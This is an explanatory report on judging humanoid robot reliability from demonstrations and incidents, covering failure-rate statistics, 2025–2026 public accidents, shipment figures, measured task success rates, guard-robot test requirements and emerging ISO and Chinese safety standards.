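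A high success rate in the scrapyard would still be weak evidence of reliability elsewhere. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who gives the example of a home with children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass wants companies to show that their robots learn from each failure, a process that makers of driverless cars have spent over a decade building. iMerit has a commercial interest in this because it sells training data, but Cass is right that more takes on the same set would not show whether the robot is safe in other places.

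### What one fall proves

A robot with an 80% success rate is 20 times as likely to fail a single attempt as one with a 99% success rate (20% versus 1%). If someone initially thought the robot was four times as likely to have a 99% success rate as an 80% one, then after seeing it fail in a single attempt, they should think the 80% rate is five times as likely as the 99% rate.

This assumes that the robot tried once and that the public would have heard about a clean landing as well. Neither assumption is safe. People share falls far more than successes, so the clip mostly tells them that at least one flip failed, out of an unknown number. The more flips there were, the less the clip proves:

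| Flips attempted | Chance of at least one fall at 99% reliability | Chance at 80% reliability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 67% | 14 |
| 30 | 26% | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |

The H2-X had been public for only a day, so 100 public flips is implausible. But anyone who would have drawn the same lesson from a fall by a G1 or a rival company's robot has to count those robots' shows too, which makes the bottom row closer to the truth. The fall is fair evidence that the H2-X's side flip was less than 99% reliable on that stage, but much weaker evidence about humanoids in general.

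Demonstrating high reliability takes many more trials than one show or film provides. If a robot fails 1% of the time, the chance that it completes $n$ runs without a failure is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 runs. About 300 runs without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 runs. Wang and colleagues reported 53 successes in 55 flips for the G1, which is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true failure rate of 11%.

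At one flip every two minutes, 300 flips take ten hours. A company could spend that long, but the joints might wear enough that it would have to replace parts during the test. A buyer would want to know how often it replaced them.

### The public record of 2025 and 2026

Other public failures can partly make up for the small sample. The OECD's AI incident monitor gathers press reports and summarises them with AI, so the details should be read with some caution.

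In December 2025 a G1 kicked an engineer while copying human movements during a test. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* lists reports that disagree on the cause. One attributes the kick to a delay between the person's movement and the robot's, another to a misjudged distance. Neither explanation involves balance. A robot can perform a kick perfectly and still hurt someone by kicking at the wrong moment or too close.

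In Chengdu, a humanoid robot ran into an elderly spectator and injured them. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* covers both this accident and a fall on stage in Shenzhen by a robot from the carmaker XPeng. The Shenzhen fall looks more like the H2-X's, but the Chengdu accident has the clearest bearing on public safety because a person was within the robot's reach.

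Another Unitree robot, an H1, broke in August 2026 during preparations for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It sprinted along an indoor track, veered off near the finish, ran into equipment and buckled at the waist (Mullick, 2026, *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*). That made the H2-X at least the second Unitree humanoid in about two months to suffer serious structural damage on camera. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* also describes robots hitting barriers and robots thrashing erratically, a failure that matters more near people.

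Unitree has also had impressive successes. It used 24 G1s and an H2 in the kung fu number at the Spring Festival Gala in early 2026, and no fall seems to have made the news. If each of the 25 robots had an 80% chance of performing without a fall, all of them would do so only 0.4% of the time. At 99% each, they would do so 78% of the time. On these figures, a show without falls is about 200 times more likely with the more reliable robots, so it is stronger evidence of reliability than the fall in Hangzhou is evidence against it.

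The calculation somewhat overstates the robots' reliability. It treats each robot's chance of success as independent, although they shared a floor, a routine and months of rehearsal. A television director can also cut away from a robot that stumbles. Even so, Unitree can make acrobatics dependable when it prepares thoroughly for one stage.

Xinhua reported that at the games, the humanoid Tien Kung Ultra ran a 100-metre heat in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, and made a standing high jump of 2.88 m. It won the final in 8.64 seconds. A race is better evidence than a film because the organisers choose the event and the time, and nobody gets a second take. Many events also ran without remote control. But headlines about winners leave out the robots that fell. If each of the 2,056 robots at the games had run once, a 1% failure rate would have meant about 20 crashes.

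Some viral clips of robot failures are staged. One that spread in the summer of 2026 seemed to show a Unitree robot in China losing control and attacking someone. Sina's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet New Yellow River, identifies the robot as a G1 running a Polish system and says that an Indonesian marketing team admitted staging the scene. Viral clips therefore exaggerate failures as well as select them, as promotional films do with successes.

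### Where humanoids work now

Calculating a failure rate from such incidents would require knowing how many hours humanoids spend working near people, and nobody seems to publish that figure. Sales figures do show where the robots go, and according to IDC, 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, stages, or government centres where staff guide robots through tasks to record training data.

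IT Home's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%* (2026) reports that the share of humanoids used for performances fell, that schools are joining universities as buyers, and that small, cheap humanoids have begun to reach households. IDC values the market for the first half of the year at more than $740 million, or about $30,000 a robot. China took 77.9% of the shipments. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000 robots.

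Other firms count differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts total shipments at just over 22,000. It attributes more than 60% of them to performances, data production and research combined, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. These shares are close to IDC's.

Smart Analytics Global is the outlier, counting about 19,100 robots and assigning more than 70% of them to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The gap is too wide to be sampling error. The firm may be counting robots that dance for hire or guide shoppers as commercial. That would be defensible, but the 70% figure would then be weak evidence of whether robots do factory work. The firm agrees that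 research, education and performances remain important for Unitree, and it still lists reliability and safety among the industry's problems.

None of the three breakdowns lists guarding or rescue as a separate category. Guancha reports that Wang Xingxing expects commercial services to adopt humanoids sooner than homes or factories, and security guarding could count as one of those services. But a typical humanoid currently works where trained staff are nearby and spectators can stand back. Even a long record without injuries in such places would be weak evidence about the safety of a robot whose job is to step between two people.

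### Measured success rates

Some developers publish success rates, which are more useful than any video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

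The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. With 61 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate probably lies between about 51% and 70%. If a 96% success rate comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true failure rate might be as high as 18%, but if it comes from 960 in 1,000, the failure rate is almost certainly close to 4%.

Google DeepMind's figures for an earlier version, from July 2026, show how many failures a film can leave out. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the humanoid Apollo with two kinds of hands. With one kind, it picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. With the other, its success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a dustpan task.

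Given ten takes, a crew would have a 98.8% chance of filming the robot screwing in the bulb at least once. Viewers would then see equally smooth clips of a task the robot nearly always completes and a task it usually fails.

None of these rates carries over to a side flip. A robot picking parts has to find objects that lie differently each time and grip them without crushing or dropping them, but it can move slowly and often try again. A robot doing a flip doesn't need to recognise anything, but it has only a fraction of a second to correct an error and can't repeat the landing.

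The consequences of failure also differ. At one part a minute, a 4% failure rate means about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, but a worker can pick up a dropped part. A robot that did one flip a day and fell in 4% of them, the rate in Wang and colleagues' G1 tests, would fall about once a month, and each fall could damage it enough to need repair. Falls in the simulated humanoid tests can't damage anything.

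A company can tailor its own tests more easily than tests designed by an outsider. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of one set of everyday tasks, who had expected some of them, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of touch. Robots beat the test within months, and he conceded that he had wildly underestimated what was possible. The company Physical Intelligence did the key and peanut butter tasks with cameras alone. It had people steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, then trained a model on the recordings.

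Hand skills are therefore improving quickly, and a failure rate from July may be out of date by Christmas. The same method is harder to apply to guarding, because nobody can record hundreds of real knife attacks. Actors can stage them, but a robot trained on staged attacks would learn how actors move, which may differ from how real attackers do.

### What guarding and rescue would require

A guard robot may never need to do a side flip, but it does need to stay upright on unprepared ground, such as wet paving, gravel, a kerb in the dark or a staircase with a bag on it. Each surface can cause its own kind of failure, so 300 clean runs on mats wouldn't show that the robot is reliable on gravel. Testing five surfaces to the 1% standard would take about 1,500 runs without a failure. A serious test would also vary the lighting and have somebody push the robot.

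The robot will still fall sometimes, and how it behaves near people when it does matters. A factory arm stays where it is when an emergency stop cuts the power, but a standing humanoid collapses. If it weighs 70 kg, it releases about 600 joules as it falls, as much as a 5 kg weight falling 12 m. Once on the floor, it must not thrash or try to stand while somebody is underneath it, and a robot missing a shin has to detect that it can't get up.

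One answer is for the robot to get down before anything goes wrong. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid built by the American company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. That makes sense in a warehouse, where the robot can resume work when the person has gone, but a robot bodyguard would be useless if it knelt whenever somebody approached.

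Recognising a threat requires the longest test. If only one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, false alarms have to be about as rare as attacks. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless encounters without a false alarm, or 300 days at 100 encounters a day. A company could run the test cheaply by letting the robot watch and record its decisions without acting on them. Testing whether it notices real attacks would be harder, because only about three would occur in that time.

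Language models may supply some of this judgment, but they can't yet replace the controller that keeps the robot upright. In tests from August 2026, Anthropic found that the models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller trained beforehand. A guard robot would probably combine a language model with a trained controller. It would have to pass tests of both working together, because a correct decision does little good if the robot falls while carrying it out. If noticing, deciding, reaching the right person, acting and staying upright each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 77% of the time.

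### Safety standards for robots that balance

A buyer can't yet rely on a certificate to settle these questions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while research on standards lagged behind the technology. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from 2025 for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards don't account for these robots' need to keep balancing or for the untrained people who will deal with them.

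The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for the balancing problem. It covers industrial robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. At least 75% of the voting members must then approve it as a draft international standard, and it must usually pass a further vote. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely much before mid-2028.

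Even then, it won't apply to most of what the H2-X does in the video, because the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It could cover a humanoid patrolling a closed warehouse at night, but not one protecting a woman in the street. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it wouldn't cover a fully remote-controlled guard in any location.

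ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is the relevant standard for robots among the public. A revised edition, which ISO says takes account of physical contact between people and robots, was in its final approval phase in mid-2026. It will replace the 2014 edition, which dates from a time when hardly anyone was selling humanoids.

CCTV's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) reports that ISO published its first standard for testing legged robots in late summer, with Chinese experts leading the work. The standard includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, because a robot that walks well on a flat floor may do badly on any of them. It measures performance and does not certify safety, but Unitree could use it to publish H2-X results that buyers could compare with a competitor's.

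China's own six standards, due to take effect in April 2027, are more concrete. Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the part on motion control, for *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Under the standards, a robot should recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, which the controller in *OmniXtreme* just meets. It should also walk at 1 m/s or more on level ground and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. E describes these figures as minimums. They would be low for a guard robot, which might have to take a knife from someone, because they allow it to miss one grasp in ten.

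The standards also recommend that a humanoid near people move no faster than 0.5 m/s, about half strolling pace. At that speed, the H2-X would take six seconds to cover the last three metres to a child in the road.
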